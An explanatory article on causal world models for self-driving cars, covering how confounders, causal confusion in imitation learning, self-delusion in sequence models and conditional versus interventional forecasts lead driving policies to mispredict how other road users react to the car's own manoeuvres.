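# Causal world models for self-driving cars: predicting how one's own actions change other road users' behaviour

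## Why a self-driving car must predict reactions to its own moves

A self-driving car decides how to move partly by predicting what the people around it will do, but those people also react to the car. Merging into dense traffic is the standard example, because whether a gap opens depends partly on what the merging car does. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates a lane of cars moving at around 5 metres per second, some of them less than 2 metres apart, which is too close for another car to fit between them. The merging car can get in only if a driver on the main road slows down for it, and some drivers do while others ignore it.

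*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) describes two ways a controller can fail to merge safely. If it is too conservative, it yields to every driver, including those who meant to let it in, and reaches the end of the ramp without merging. If it is too aggressive, it cuts in front of drivers who don't intend to yield and risks a crash.

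Other manoeuvres have the same structure. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, where waiting, creeping and accelerating each change how other people respond and what the car can find out. A mildly assertive merge may cause no collision but still set off a chain of braking further back. Researchers call the vehicle whose decisions they are studying the ego vehicle. The other road users are all other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

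### What is inside a driving system

Engineers traditionally split the driving task between separate programs. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path for the ego vehicle, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end system instead uses a single neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. Both designs produce a driving policy, the programmed or learned rule that turns what the ego vehicle senses into its next action.

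Companies disagree about how much of the driving a single network should handle. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, favours fewer and larger models but rejects the pure end-to-end design. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that engineers struggle to find out how such a system reached a decision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, warns that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo is not a neutral source, because it has a long head start over those competitors to defend.

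Waymo's own system is somewhere in between. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), encoders process the sensor data and pass the result to a decoder, which predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the ego vehicle's path. Waymo trains the encoders and decoder together, end to end. The model also outputs readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layout, and a separate layer checks the proposed paths.

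Waymo calls this a world model. The term means a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop, usually given a proposed action by the ego vehicle. Researchers apply it to anything from a compact numerical summary of a scene to a generator of realistic video. For the merge, the architecture matters less than correctly estimating the chance that the driver behind will yield if the ego vehicle moves over. Every driving policy has to get this estimate right, whether it makes an explicit forecast or encodes the estimate implicitly in its weights.

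### Passive prediction and the freezing robot

Most work on prediction has been on passive prediction, which forecasts other road users from the past alone, without regard to what the ego vehicle will do. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) write the standard task as a function that takes the last few seconds of observations and returns a probability distribution over the next few seconds. The formula does not include the ego vehicle's next move. Researchers usually score such forecasts against recordings, without a planner, and Wang and colleagues warn that a better score does not necessarily improve the driving system as a whole.

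A planner that receives passive forecasts treats other road users as moving obstacles and searches for a free path between them. In a dense scene it finds none, so the vehicle stops or takes a long detour. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the two usual explanations. The first is that forecasts become less certain further ahead, until the places where somebody might be cover every route. The second is that the robot has no model of how it and the people around it cooperate.

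Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, assumed perfect forecasts to argue that cooperation is the deciding factor. If a planner knew the exact future path of each of n pedestrians, it would penalize a route only for its length and for running into those fixed paths. As n grows, the paths fill the fixed floor area, and the penalty for even the best route rises without limit. Uncertainty about the paths can only increase that penalty. Better forecasts therefore help in sparse crowds but stop helping in dense ones. People get through dense crowds because others make room for them, and a forecast that leaves out the robot's influence on pedestrians cannot capture this.

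Trautman then tested the idea in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that modelled mutual avoidance did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The more cautious planner was less safe largely because sudden evasive manoeuvres are themselves risky. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to avoid people. These tests used a small robot among pedestrians, and a car on a ramp has less room to manoeuvre.

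Assuming that everybody will give way is no better than assuming that nobody will. Trautman expected it to make a robot overaggressive and possibly dangerous, and Bouton and colleagues measured something close to this in a simulated merge. They gave each driver on the main road a hidden cooperation level between 0 (ignores the merging car) and 1 (slows down if the merging car seems likely to arrive first). Several planners attempted 1,000 merges each. The planner that assumed full cooperation was the quickest, while the one that assumed no cooperation was the slowest and most often reached the 50-second time limit. Both collided in well over 1% of runs, so assuming that no one would cooperate did not make merging safe either.

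Knowing the hidden cooperation levels helped a great deal. When given the true levels, the same search method had no collisions, though it still timed out fairly often. A policy that learned by trial and error collided in 2% of runs when it received only positions and speeds, and in about 0.6% when it also received the cooperation levels or a running estimate of them. These simulated drivers obey a formula that the researchers wrote, so the percentages are useful for comparing planners but are weak evidence about real ramps. When Bouton and colleagues trained the learning policy in dense traffic from the start, it ended up sitting still in the merge lane, so they had to begin with lighter traffic to get it moving.

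Overly timid driving has also been reported on real streets. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) reports complaints about Waymo cars that sat for minutes behind badly parked vehicles or hesitated too long when merging, and says that the cars now drive more assertively. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, says the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones become disruptive. Neither article establishes that passive prediction caused the timid driving, since a planner with very wide safety margins would have looked much the same to an observer.

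### Seeing, doing and imagining

Passive prediction can also be wrong, and causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, provides the terms to describe how. Its basic tool is the causal graph, which draws each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow from cause to effect. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the main idea with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The arrow runs from the pressure to the gauge, so someone can learn about the pressure by reading the gauge, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure.

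Forcing the needle is an intervention. The notation do(a) means setting an action or variable to a, whatever would normally have led to it, and on the graph it deletes every arrow that points into that variable. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges causal questions in three levels around this distinction:

- Association, or seeing: P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happened.
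- Intervention, or doing: P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody makes x happen.
- Counterfactual, or imagining: the probability that y would have happened under x, in a case where something else happened instead.

Howard's *Causal Discovery* uses a convoy of two cars to distinguish association, intervention and counterfactuals. A camera on a bridge can measure association by recording how often the rear car brakes just after the front car does. In an intervention, the front driver brakes at random moments, so any matching pattern in the rear car's braking must be a response. A counterfactual question is whether, in one recorded episode where both cars braked, the rear car would have braked if the front car had not. Howard points out that nobody can responsibly run the random-braking experiment on a public road, which is a large part of why the subject is hard.

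Pearl argues that passive recordings alone, however many there are, cannot show what an action would cause. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The hierarchy runs from observation to intervention to counterfactuals, and for almost every causal system, data from one level are not enough to answer questions at higher levels. But someone who already knows part of the causal graph and has measured the right variables can often calculate an action's effect from observational data.

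### The merge in numbers

Suppose that in half of all cases the driver in the target lane is already making room before anybody merges. Call this Z. Human drivers are good at noticing it: they merge in 90% of cases when Z holds and in 10% when it does not. After a merge, the other driver yields with probability 0.95 if Z holds and 0.40 if it does not. (These are made-up figures, chosen to keep the sums short.)

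Z is a confounder because it influences both the ego car's merge and the other road user's yielding. The two therefore correlate beyond any effect that one has on the other.

Now a developer trains a predictor on a vast archive of human merges in which nobody recorded Z. Humans merge half the time overall (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5), and Z holds in 0.45 / 0.5 = 90% of the cases where they do. So the archive gives:

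P(yield | merge) = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895

The ego vehicle, however, cannot detect Z, and merges because its route requires it to. The arrow from Z to the merge is gone. Z therefore holds in half of its merges, as it does in traffic generally, and Pearl's adjustment formula weights the two cases accordingly:

P(yield | do(merge)) = 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.675

When a policy merges without looking first, the risk that the other driver fails to yield is 32.5%, about three times the 10.5% estimated from the archive. The archive's yield probability of 0.895 is correct for merges by human drivers, because they look before they move. Ten times as many recordings would only make that estimate more precise.

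At the counterfactual level, the question is whether the other driver would have yielded to a merge in a recorded episode where the human driver waited. Drivers who wait have mostly seen that nobody is making room, so Z holds in only 10% of these episodes, and the probability is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.455. The same archive and manoeuvre therefore give a probability of 0.895, 0.675 or 0.455, depending on the question.

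Suppose instead that the model observes Z. When the other driver is making room, the probability of yielding is 0.95, whether a human chose the merge or a computer imposed it. Otherwise, it is 0.40 in both cases. Once the model takes Z into account, predictions learned from human merges therefore also hold for merges the computer imposes. The car's actual risk falls only if the planner also uses Z, merging when the other driver is making room (a 5% risk) and holding back otherwise (when merging would carry a 60% risk). A policy that receives Z but merges regardless still has a 32.5% risk.

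This turns a question about causation into one about sensors and model inputs. On a real road, Z might be a slight easing off the accelerator or a turn of the head. Even if a camera captures these cues, the software may discard them, for instance by giving the predictor only a box with a position and a speed.

Partial information about Z reduces the error in some cases and increases it in others. Suppose a detector correctly reports whether the other driver is making room 80% of the time. When it reports room, the chance of yielding estimated from the archive is 93.5%, while the true chance for an imposed merge is 84%. When it reports no room, the estimate is 78% and the true chance is 51%, a wider gap than with no detector. This is because humans who merged despite a "no room" reading had usually seen something the detector missed.

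Developers also cannot tell from the archive whether they have found every confounder. Pearl notes that the data can neither support nor refute the graph behind the adjustment formula, in which Z is the only common cause. Developers have to draw that graph from knowledge of how people drive.

A self-driving car can learn about another driver by making a small move and watching the response. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes a planner that starts with the same estimate of every driver's willingness to yield, then revises it for each driver based on how they respond to the car's intentions. Bouton and colleagues' method similarly updates the probability that a driver is cooperative at each step, by comparing how the driver moved with how a fully cooperative driver and a fully uncooperative one would have moved.

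Recordings of a company's own driverless cars may also help. Waymo has more autonomous than human-driven mileage to learn from. For the autonomous miles, its engineers can in principle look up all the information the policy had when it chose to merge. These logs still don't show what would happen in merges the policy never attempts. Simulation can fill in those cases only if the simulated drivers react as real ones would. In a plain replay of a recording, the surrounding traffic is, as Waymo puts it, "completely indifferent to your actions".

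Giving a world model the proposed action as an input does not remove the problem either. If its developers trained it on human merges and left out Z, the model can still return 0.895 when given "merge" as a command. Ma and colleagues make the general point that conditioning on an action does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody chose. A policy that copies human merges can make the same error, since it can learn to merge without the glance that made merging safe.

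## How models trained on recorded driving learn the wrong causes

Imitation learning trains a driving policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, feeds a network what the driver could see at each moment and adjusts the network until its output matches what the driver did. In the merge example, the recordings lacked something the driver had used. Recordings also contain many things that accompany a driver's action without causing it, and behavioural cloning cannot distinguish these from the driver's actual reasons.

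### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Model A can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on, whereas model B has to brake in response to a pedestrian in the road. When model A drives the car itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, and it brakes only when the light is on, so it never starts braking and drives worse than model B despite having more information.

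Testing on more recordings would not expose the fault, because a human is still driving in them and the dashboard light still predicts braking. The light and the braking are correlated because of a confounder, the driver's action a moment earlier. A driver who was braking then has the light on now and is usually still braking. When the policy takes over, its own actions replace the driver's earlier ones, and the old correlation no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues argue that a robust policy has to match P(action | do(input)), which describes how the driver would act if something outside the normal driving process set the input. For example, if somebody turned on the dashboard light with a hidden switch, the driver would not brake in response.

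"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments on five simulated tasks: getting a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. It compares identical networks trained on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in held-out demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when it played.

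These researchers added the misleading signal themselves, so for evidence closer to driving they also reproduce results that Wang and co-workers obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's own past path had a lower error on held-out recordings than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989). When it drove, it covered little more than half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had about twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied a lot between runs. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used driving simulator, likewise treats a low error on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive.

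The remedy is to find out which inputs the expert used. The expert could have used any subset of the n inputs, so there are 2ⁿ possibilities. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover them all by hiding a random subset of inputs at each training step and telling the network which ones are hidden. They then search for the right subset by letting the network act with different subsets and recording its score, or by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. A simple regression estimates how much each input helps or hurts, so they don't have to try every subset. On the hill and hopping tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to find the correct inputs.

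This remedy needs inputs that each represent one thing. A camera image does not provide such inputs, so the researchers first had to use another network to compress each game screen into 30 or 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed the inputs of the hill task together, performance fell. Asking the expert did not work for the Atari games, so the remaining option is trial runs. For a car, this means letting candidate policies drive, including the one that brakes only when its brake light is on, so developers would have to do it in a simulator.

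### Inertia and copied actions

The inertia problem is one of two common forms of causal confusion in driving. In recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so a policy that receives the car's own speed as an input can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. It may then fail to move off when the road is clear.

A policy trained on recorded driving can learn to repeat the driver's previous action, which is known as the copycat problem. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. If the recording has 200 frames, a policy that always repeats the driver's last action gets 199 of them right. It is wrong only when the light changes, so on the road it would never set off. A network can learn to do this even if it isn't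 given the previous action, because it can work it out by comparing two successive camera frames. Developers usually include earlier frames because a single image does not show how fast other vehicles are moving.

Wen and colleagues tested whether imitators copy their own previous actions. They trained policies for six simulated robots and measured how well the previous nine actions alone predicted the next one. The imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's for all six robots. For the hopping robot, the error in predicting the imitator's actions was about an eighth of that for the expert's. One walking robot fell because its knee kept repeating the same movement, and some running robots never started to move.

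Their solution adds a second network, trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and penalizes the policy whenever this network succeeds. Removing all information about the previous action would harm the policy, because successive actions legitimately have much in common. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so that the penalty applies only to information about the previous action that the next one does not share. This worked well on the simulated robots and needed nothing beyond the recorded demonstrations, but developers must know in advance which variable is misleading.

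A policy that is denied one shortcut can learn another. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of fast drone flight, describes a policy that copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead.

Recent driving policies mostly try to limit the influence of the car's own motion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the shortcut to network designs that mix the car's motion with the scene from the start, and its planner keeps the two apart. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026), a fully open training recipe from KE:SAI, mainly targets two problems. The first is the copycat problem, and the typical failure it describes is a policy that extrapolates its current speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The second is that policies tend to steer towards the route markers they receive,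 even when a marker lies off the road.

KE:SAI trains a 68-million-parameter network on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, in three stages:

- In pretraining, the network learns only to perceive the scene from the front camera.
- In midtraining, it gains a planner, which receives the car's speed and learns to drive without route markers.
- In posttraining, the planner also receives markers 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Training drops each marker 91% of the time, so about three quarters of the examples have none.

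With the same amount of compute, withholding the markers until the last stage worked better than supplying them from the start. On six benchmarks, a single set of weights performed about as well as the best published policies trained only by imitation. However, the network eventually receives the car's speed and a camera frame from one second earlier, from which it could infer its own recent motion. The recipe therefore makes the network less likely to rely on the shortcut during training but does not remove the shortcut.

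Whether a benchmark detects such shortcuts depends on its scenes. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a planner with no camera input that scored competitively on nuScenes, a popular set of recordings, using little more than the car's own motion and a navigation command. In most of those scenes, the car drives straight ahead. NAVSIM, a later benchmark, excludes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed. The planner without a camera fails on Bench2Drive, another benchmark, which uses 44 interactive scenarios in a simulator.

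Researchers disagree about whether the underlying problem is causal confusion. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, report that some work blames covariate shift instead, in which a policy's small errors carry it into situations that the expert never demonstrated. In either case, the general remedy is to let the policy act and have an expert label the situations it gets into, which takes a lot of effort. The less demanding fixes each address one form of the problem, and none has been shown to work on another. Guo and colleagues conclude that the problem remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning". *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) treats imitation as a way to give a policy a good start, because imitation alone cannot keep it safe over long stretches in unfamiliar conditions.

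More data does not always help either. Guo and colleagues study robot arms whose human operator sometimes takes over. They train a small add-on network to correct the main policy by outputting the operator's action minus the main policy's action. If the add-on also receives the main policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and they prove that its task then becomes the same as imitating the operator from scratch. Recording more takeovers does not change this, so they withhold the main policy's action from the add-on.

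### When a model treats its own action as evidence

A sequence model, such as the transformers behind chatbots, predicts each item in a series from the items before it. Developers can train one on alternating observations and driving actions, then let it drive by choosing the action it predicts an expert would take next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method can fail even when the model has learned the recorded sequences perfectly.

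Ortega and colleagues illustrate an error they call self-delusion with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and treats its own choice like one of the expert's, so it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

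The mistake is visible in the formula for updating beliefs. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to":

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take action a given the hidden fact θ. It belongs in the formula when an expert who knew θ chose the action. When the model chose the action without knowing θ, the action carries no information about θ, so the formula should omit the factor.

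In driving, θ could be whether the driver behind in the next lane intends to yield. Suppose that half of drivers do. At each second, a human who can read the other driver edges over with probability 0.8 if that driver intends to yield and 0.1 if not. The gap fails to widen during that second with probability 0.3 if the driver intends to yield and 0.9 if not. (The figures are invented, and they treat each second as independent once the other driver's intention is fixed.) The ego vehicle edges over, and the gap does not widen. The probability that the other driver intends to yield then develops as follows:

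| Seconds of edging over with no wider gap | Own action treated as evidence, P(θ \| a, o) | Own action treated as an intervention, P(θ \| do(a), o) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% |

Each second without a wider gap divides the odds that the other driver will yield by three. But the model that conditions on its own action also multiplies those odds by eight each second the car keeps edging over, because humans rarely do that unless they have seen a reason to. Its estimate of the odds therefore rises by a factor of about 2.7 every second, even though the other driver isn't making room.

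The same error can arise when a developer uses a model to generate the actions that go with a desired result, such as a completed merge. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the goal is an action too, so conditioning on it also gives the model false information about the hidden fact, θ. The delusion disappears if the model can observe θ, and it shrinks if the observations are rich enough to reveal θ indirectly. Otherwise the model has to treat its past actions as interventions, which requires knowing which variables influence which. The researchers show that developers can teach a network to do this with counterfactual error signals. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, avoids the error because its formulas treat the action as a setting chosen from outside.

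### Forecasts that depend on irrelevant road users

Prediction models can pick up misleading cues too. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Agents*, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user who influenced the recording vehicle at any point. A road user counted as relevant if at least one of the five had marked it. The researchers chose this generous rule because wrongly deleting a relevant road user would spoil the test. On average, only 13% of road users counted as relevant.

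The labels cover only direct influence. In a queue of five cars, labellers were to mark the car immediately ahead, even though braking at the front of the queue would eventually affect the recording vehicle. The labels are also matters of judgement, and about a quarter of the relevant road users were marked by only one of the five labellers.

The researchers then deleted all the irrelevant road users and had several forecasting models predict the recording vehicle's path again. The correct answer should not have changed. They measured each model's error as the distance between the real path and the closest of its six predicted paths. In the average scene, this error changed by 25% to 38%, depending on the model.

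That figure counts changes in both directions, and many of them cancelled out. For MultiPath++, the error changed by an average of 0.141 metres per scene, but the mean error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, about 5%. The error barely changed in most scenes, but in a few it shifted by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, the forecast missed a right turn after the irrelevant road users were removed.

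Deleting every irrelevant road user also leaves an unusually empty road. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change in error across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres. The models therefore distinguished between the two groups to some extent, and part of the 0.131-metre change probably comes from showing them scenes unlike their training data. The researchers also found that some forecasts did not follow the road layout once the irrelevant vehicles were gone, which suggests that the models had been using other vehicles to work out where the road was, even though they had a map.

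Training on more data made the models less sensitive, as did randomly deleting stationary road users during training. For one version of MultiPath++, these deletions cut the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also improved ordinary accuracy. But a forecast that ignores parked cars may still be wrong about how a relevant driver will react to a merge. Deleting road users from recordings cannot test this, because the recordings don't show how that driver would have reacted.

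### What a robust agent must have learned

Causal confusion and self-delusion show that a policy can fit its recordings well without learning what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that performs well under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its design or training. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and the changes are interventions and random mixtures of interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

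The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether the car ahead will brake, and the car brakes 80% of the time when a pedestrian steps out. An experimenter makes a pedestrian step out in a fraction q of trials and prevents the car from braking in the rest. The chance of braking is 0.8q, so an optimal forecaster switches from predicting "no braking" to predicting "braking" when 0.8q passes one half, at q = 0.625. An observer who sees the switch can recover the 80% by dividing 0.5 by 0.625. Repeating the procedure without the pedestrian gives a second probability, and if the two differ, the pedestrian influences the braking.

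The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent has to perform well under all such interventions on every variable that matters, including ones it cannot observe. If it is only nearly optimal, its decisions reveal an approximate model, from which weak causal links may be missing.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. If one action were always best, the agent would not need to know anything.
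- The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only where the probabilities balance exactly.
- The agent's decision must not change anything in the environment that affects its score.

Passive prediction satisfies the last condition because a forecast does not affect how other cars move, but merging violates it because the other driver reacts. The 2024 theorem therefore does not cover the central case for a self-driving car. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this restriction but expect the result can be extended, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

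Ceriscioli and Mohan took up that extension in 2025. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, uses a self-driving car that affects lane occupancy, traffic flow and other drivers' behaviour as an example of what the original theorem leaves out. Their algorithm recovers the causal model from an optimal agent's decisions even when those decisions change the environment, but it assumes that the probabilities for everything the action directly influences are already known. In a merge, those include the probabilities of the other driver's response, which a self-driving car most needs to learn. Their later conference paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), proves that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect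 the environment.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can pursue many different goals in an environment with fixed dynamics, where its actions change the state. They prove that the agent's policy contains a model of P(next state | state, action), and that this model must be more accurate if the agent can complete longer sequences of sub-goals. If an optimal agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals, a transition probability of 50% can be recovered from its policy to within 10 percentage points. An agent that optimises only for the immediate next step need not have learned such a model.

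This result covers the effects of actions, but it assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, whereas on a road the other driver's intention is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state. Richens and colleagues also show that pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment, because an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables influences the other.

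None of these theorems implies that a policy with good benchmark scores has a causal model, since no benchmark covers anything like the required range of changes. The theorems also limit what training can achieve because, as Richens and Everitt note, an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, however strong the incentive. If recordings of human merges do not determine how other drivers respond when a car merges without looking, a policy trained only on those recordings cannot be reliably robust when it merges that way.

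## Predicting how others will respond to a planned manoeuvre

Before a car merges, its planner has to compare how the driver behind will respond if the car moves over and if the car waits. Passive prediction gives the same forecast for both plans. In 2021, researchers at Waymo built prediction models that take the plan as an input. A group at Berkeley soon objected that a planner relying on such forecasts would be overconfident.

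### Conditional behaviour prediction

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that predicts what other road users will do if the ego vehicle follows a given path. The model receives the road layout, everyone's recent movements, and a complete future path for the ego vehicle, called the query. It returns a probability distribution over the other road users' future paths given that query. A planner can submit one path that merges and another that waits, then compare the predictions.

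Developers can train such a model on recorded traffic, without experiments on the road. The recording contains what both cars did next, so the developers give the model one car's real future path and score its forecast for the other car.

Tolstaya and colleagues also use the model to measure how strongly two drivers interact. Let r be the future path of one car and h that of the other. If the forecast p(h | r) is nearly the same as p(h), then knowing the first car's path reveals little about the second. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and the interaction score averages it over the paths the first car might take:

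I(h; r) = average over r of KL( p(h | r) ‖ p(h) )

The mutual information between two road users' futures is zero when those futures are independent. It helps developers find interactive scenes in large archives and decide which road users should get the most computing time. But it is the same in both directions, so it does not show which driver influences the other, or whether either does. If two drivers respond to the same traffic light, their futures are correlated even though neither affects the other.

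### Observing a path and imposing it

In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue that it is risky for a planner to query a conditional model. In their example, a robot car plans to push into a roundabout ahead of a human driver who has right of way. The conditional model predicts that the human will certainly yield, as if the human knew the robot car's whole plan in advance. In reality, the human sees only what the robot car has done so far and may keep going.

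The two distributions are:

- Conditional: p(x_h | x_r), the human's future path among cases where the robot car was observed to follow path x_r.
- Interventional: p(x_h | do(x_r)), the human's future path if something makes the robot car follow x_r whatever the human does.

Both also depend on where the two cars start and how fast they are going, which the notation leaves out.

The causal graph has one node for each car at each time step. When people drive both cars, each car's state depends on both cars' previous states, so arrows run from each node to both cars' nodes at the next step. Imposing a path on the robot car deletes every arrow into its nodes, including those from the human's earlier states. The arrows from the robot car to the human's car remain, so the human still reacts to the robot car.

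The same difference appears in the formulas. With hₜ and rₜ for the states of the human's car and the robot car at step t, and ∏ₜ for multiplication over all steps, the graph gives:

p(x_h | x_r) ∝ ∏ₜ p(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) × p(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

p(x_h | do(x_r)) = ∏ₜ p(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

The extra factor in the first line is the probability that a human driver in the robot car's place would have made each of its moves, given what the other driver had just done. It raises the probability of futures in which the other driver's behaviour gave the robot car a reason to make those moves. The same kind of factor causes self-delusion by distorting beliefs about a hidden fact, but here it distorts the forecast even when nothing is hidden.

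In an invented example, drivers A and B approach a junction. A eases off during the first second in 30% of cases. During the next second, B accelerates across the junction in 90% of cases if A has eased off, and in 5% if not. Among recordings where B accelerated, A had eased off in 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035) = 89% of cases. Given that B accelerates in the second second, a conditional model therefore predicts an 89% chance that A eases off in the first. If a computer replaces B and has already decided to accelerate in the second second, the chance is still 30%, because its decision cannot affect what A did a second earlier.

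### Two cars and a crossing point

Tang and colleagues simulated this problem with a human-driven car and a robot car heading for a point where their paths cross. Both start 15 metres away, the human at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. The human's acceleration is set by the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers speed up and slow down, plus random variation at every step. The car that would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed has right of way, and the other aims to stop there. At the start, the human is 1.9 seconds away and the robot car 3 seconds, so the human has right of way.

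The robot car then accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 metres per second. If the human held a steady 8 metres per second, the robot car would reach the crossing point after 1.75 seconds and the human after 1.875, which is close enough for a collision. The robot car would gain right of way only after most of a second. By then the human would be about 8 metres from the crossing point and would have to brake at about 4 m/s² to stop in time, which is harder than the driver model's comfortable braking setting of 1.5 m/s².

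To find out what would really happen, the researchers simulated the robot car following its planned path many times. For the conditional forecast, they used likelihood weighting, which simulates the human alongside the planned path, then weights each run by how probable the robot car's moves would have been if a human had been driving it. Runs in which the human slowed early get high weights because a driver with a clear road speeds up, while runs in which the human kept going get low weights because few people would accelerate into that situation.

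Each distribution comes from 10,000 runs. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carries out the plan, the human sometimes does not yield, and the cars can collide. Even humans who yield start braking much later than in the conditional forecast. A planner using that forecast would rate crossing at high speed as safe.

The example is deliberately extreme. The plan is very aggressive, and the random variation in acceleration has a standard deviation of 4 m/s², which is large for ordinary driving. The example proves that the conditional forecast can be badly wrong even when the forecaster knows the exact rules both drivers follow, but it does not show how often this happens on real roads.

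### Why accuracy scores favour the riskier forecast

Testing on recorded data cannot reveal this error. The recorded drivers chose each move in response to the traffic around them, rather than having a path imposed on them, so the outcomes follow the conditional distribution. In the invented junction example, the human had eased off in 89% of the recordings where the other car accelerated. A forecast of 89% therefore scores well, and the correct interventional forecast of 30% looks wrong. Tang and colleagues conclude that a conditional model will always win if accuracy on recorded data is the only criterion.

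Waymo researchers later measured this advantage within a single model. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecaster that works like a language model but predicts short movements instead of words. The researchers tested it on pairs of interacting road users. On the main accuracy measure, where higher is better, it scored 0.395 without the first road user's future path, 0.410 (3.7% higher) when that path was revealed step by step, and 0.427 (8.2% higher) when the whole path was revealed at once.

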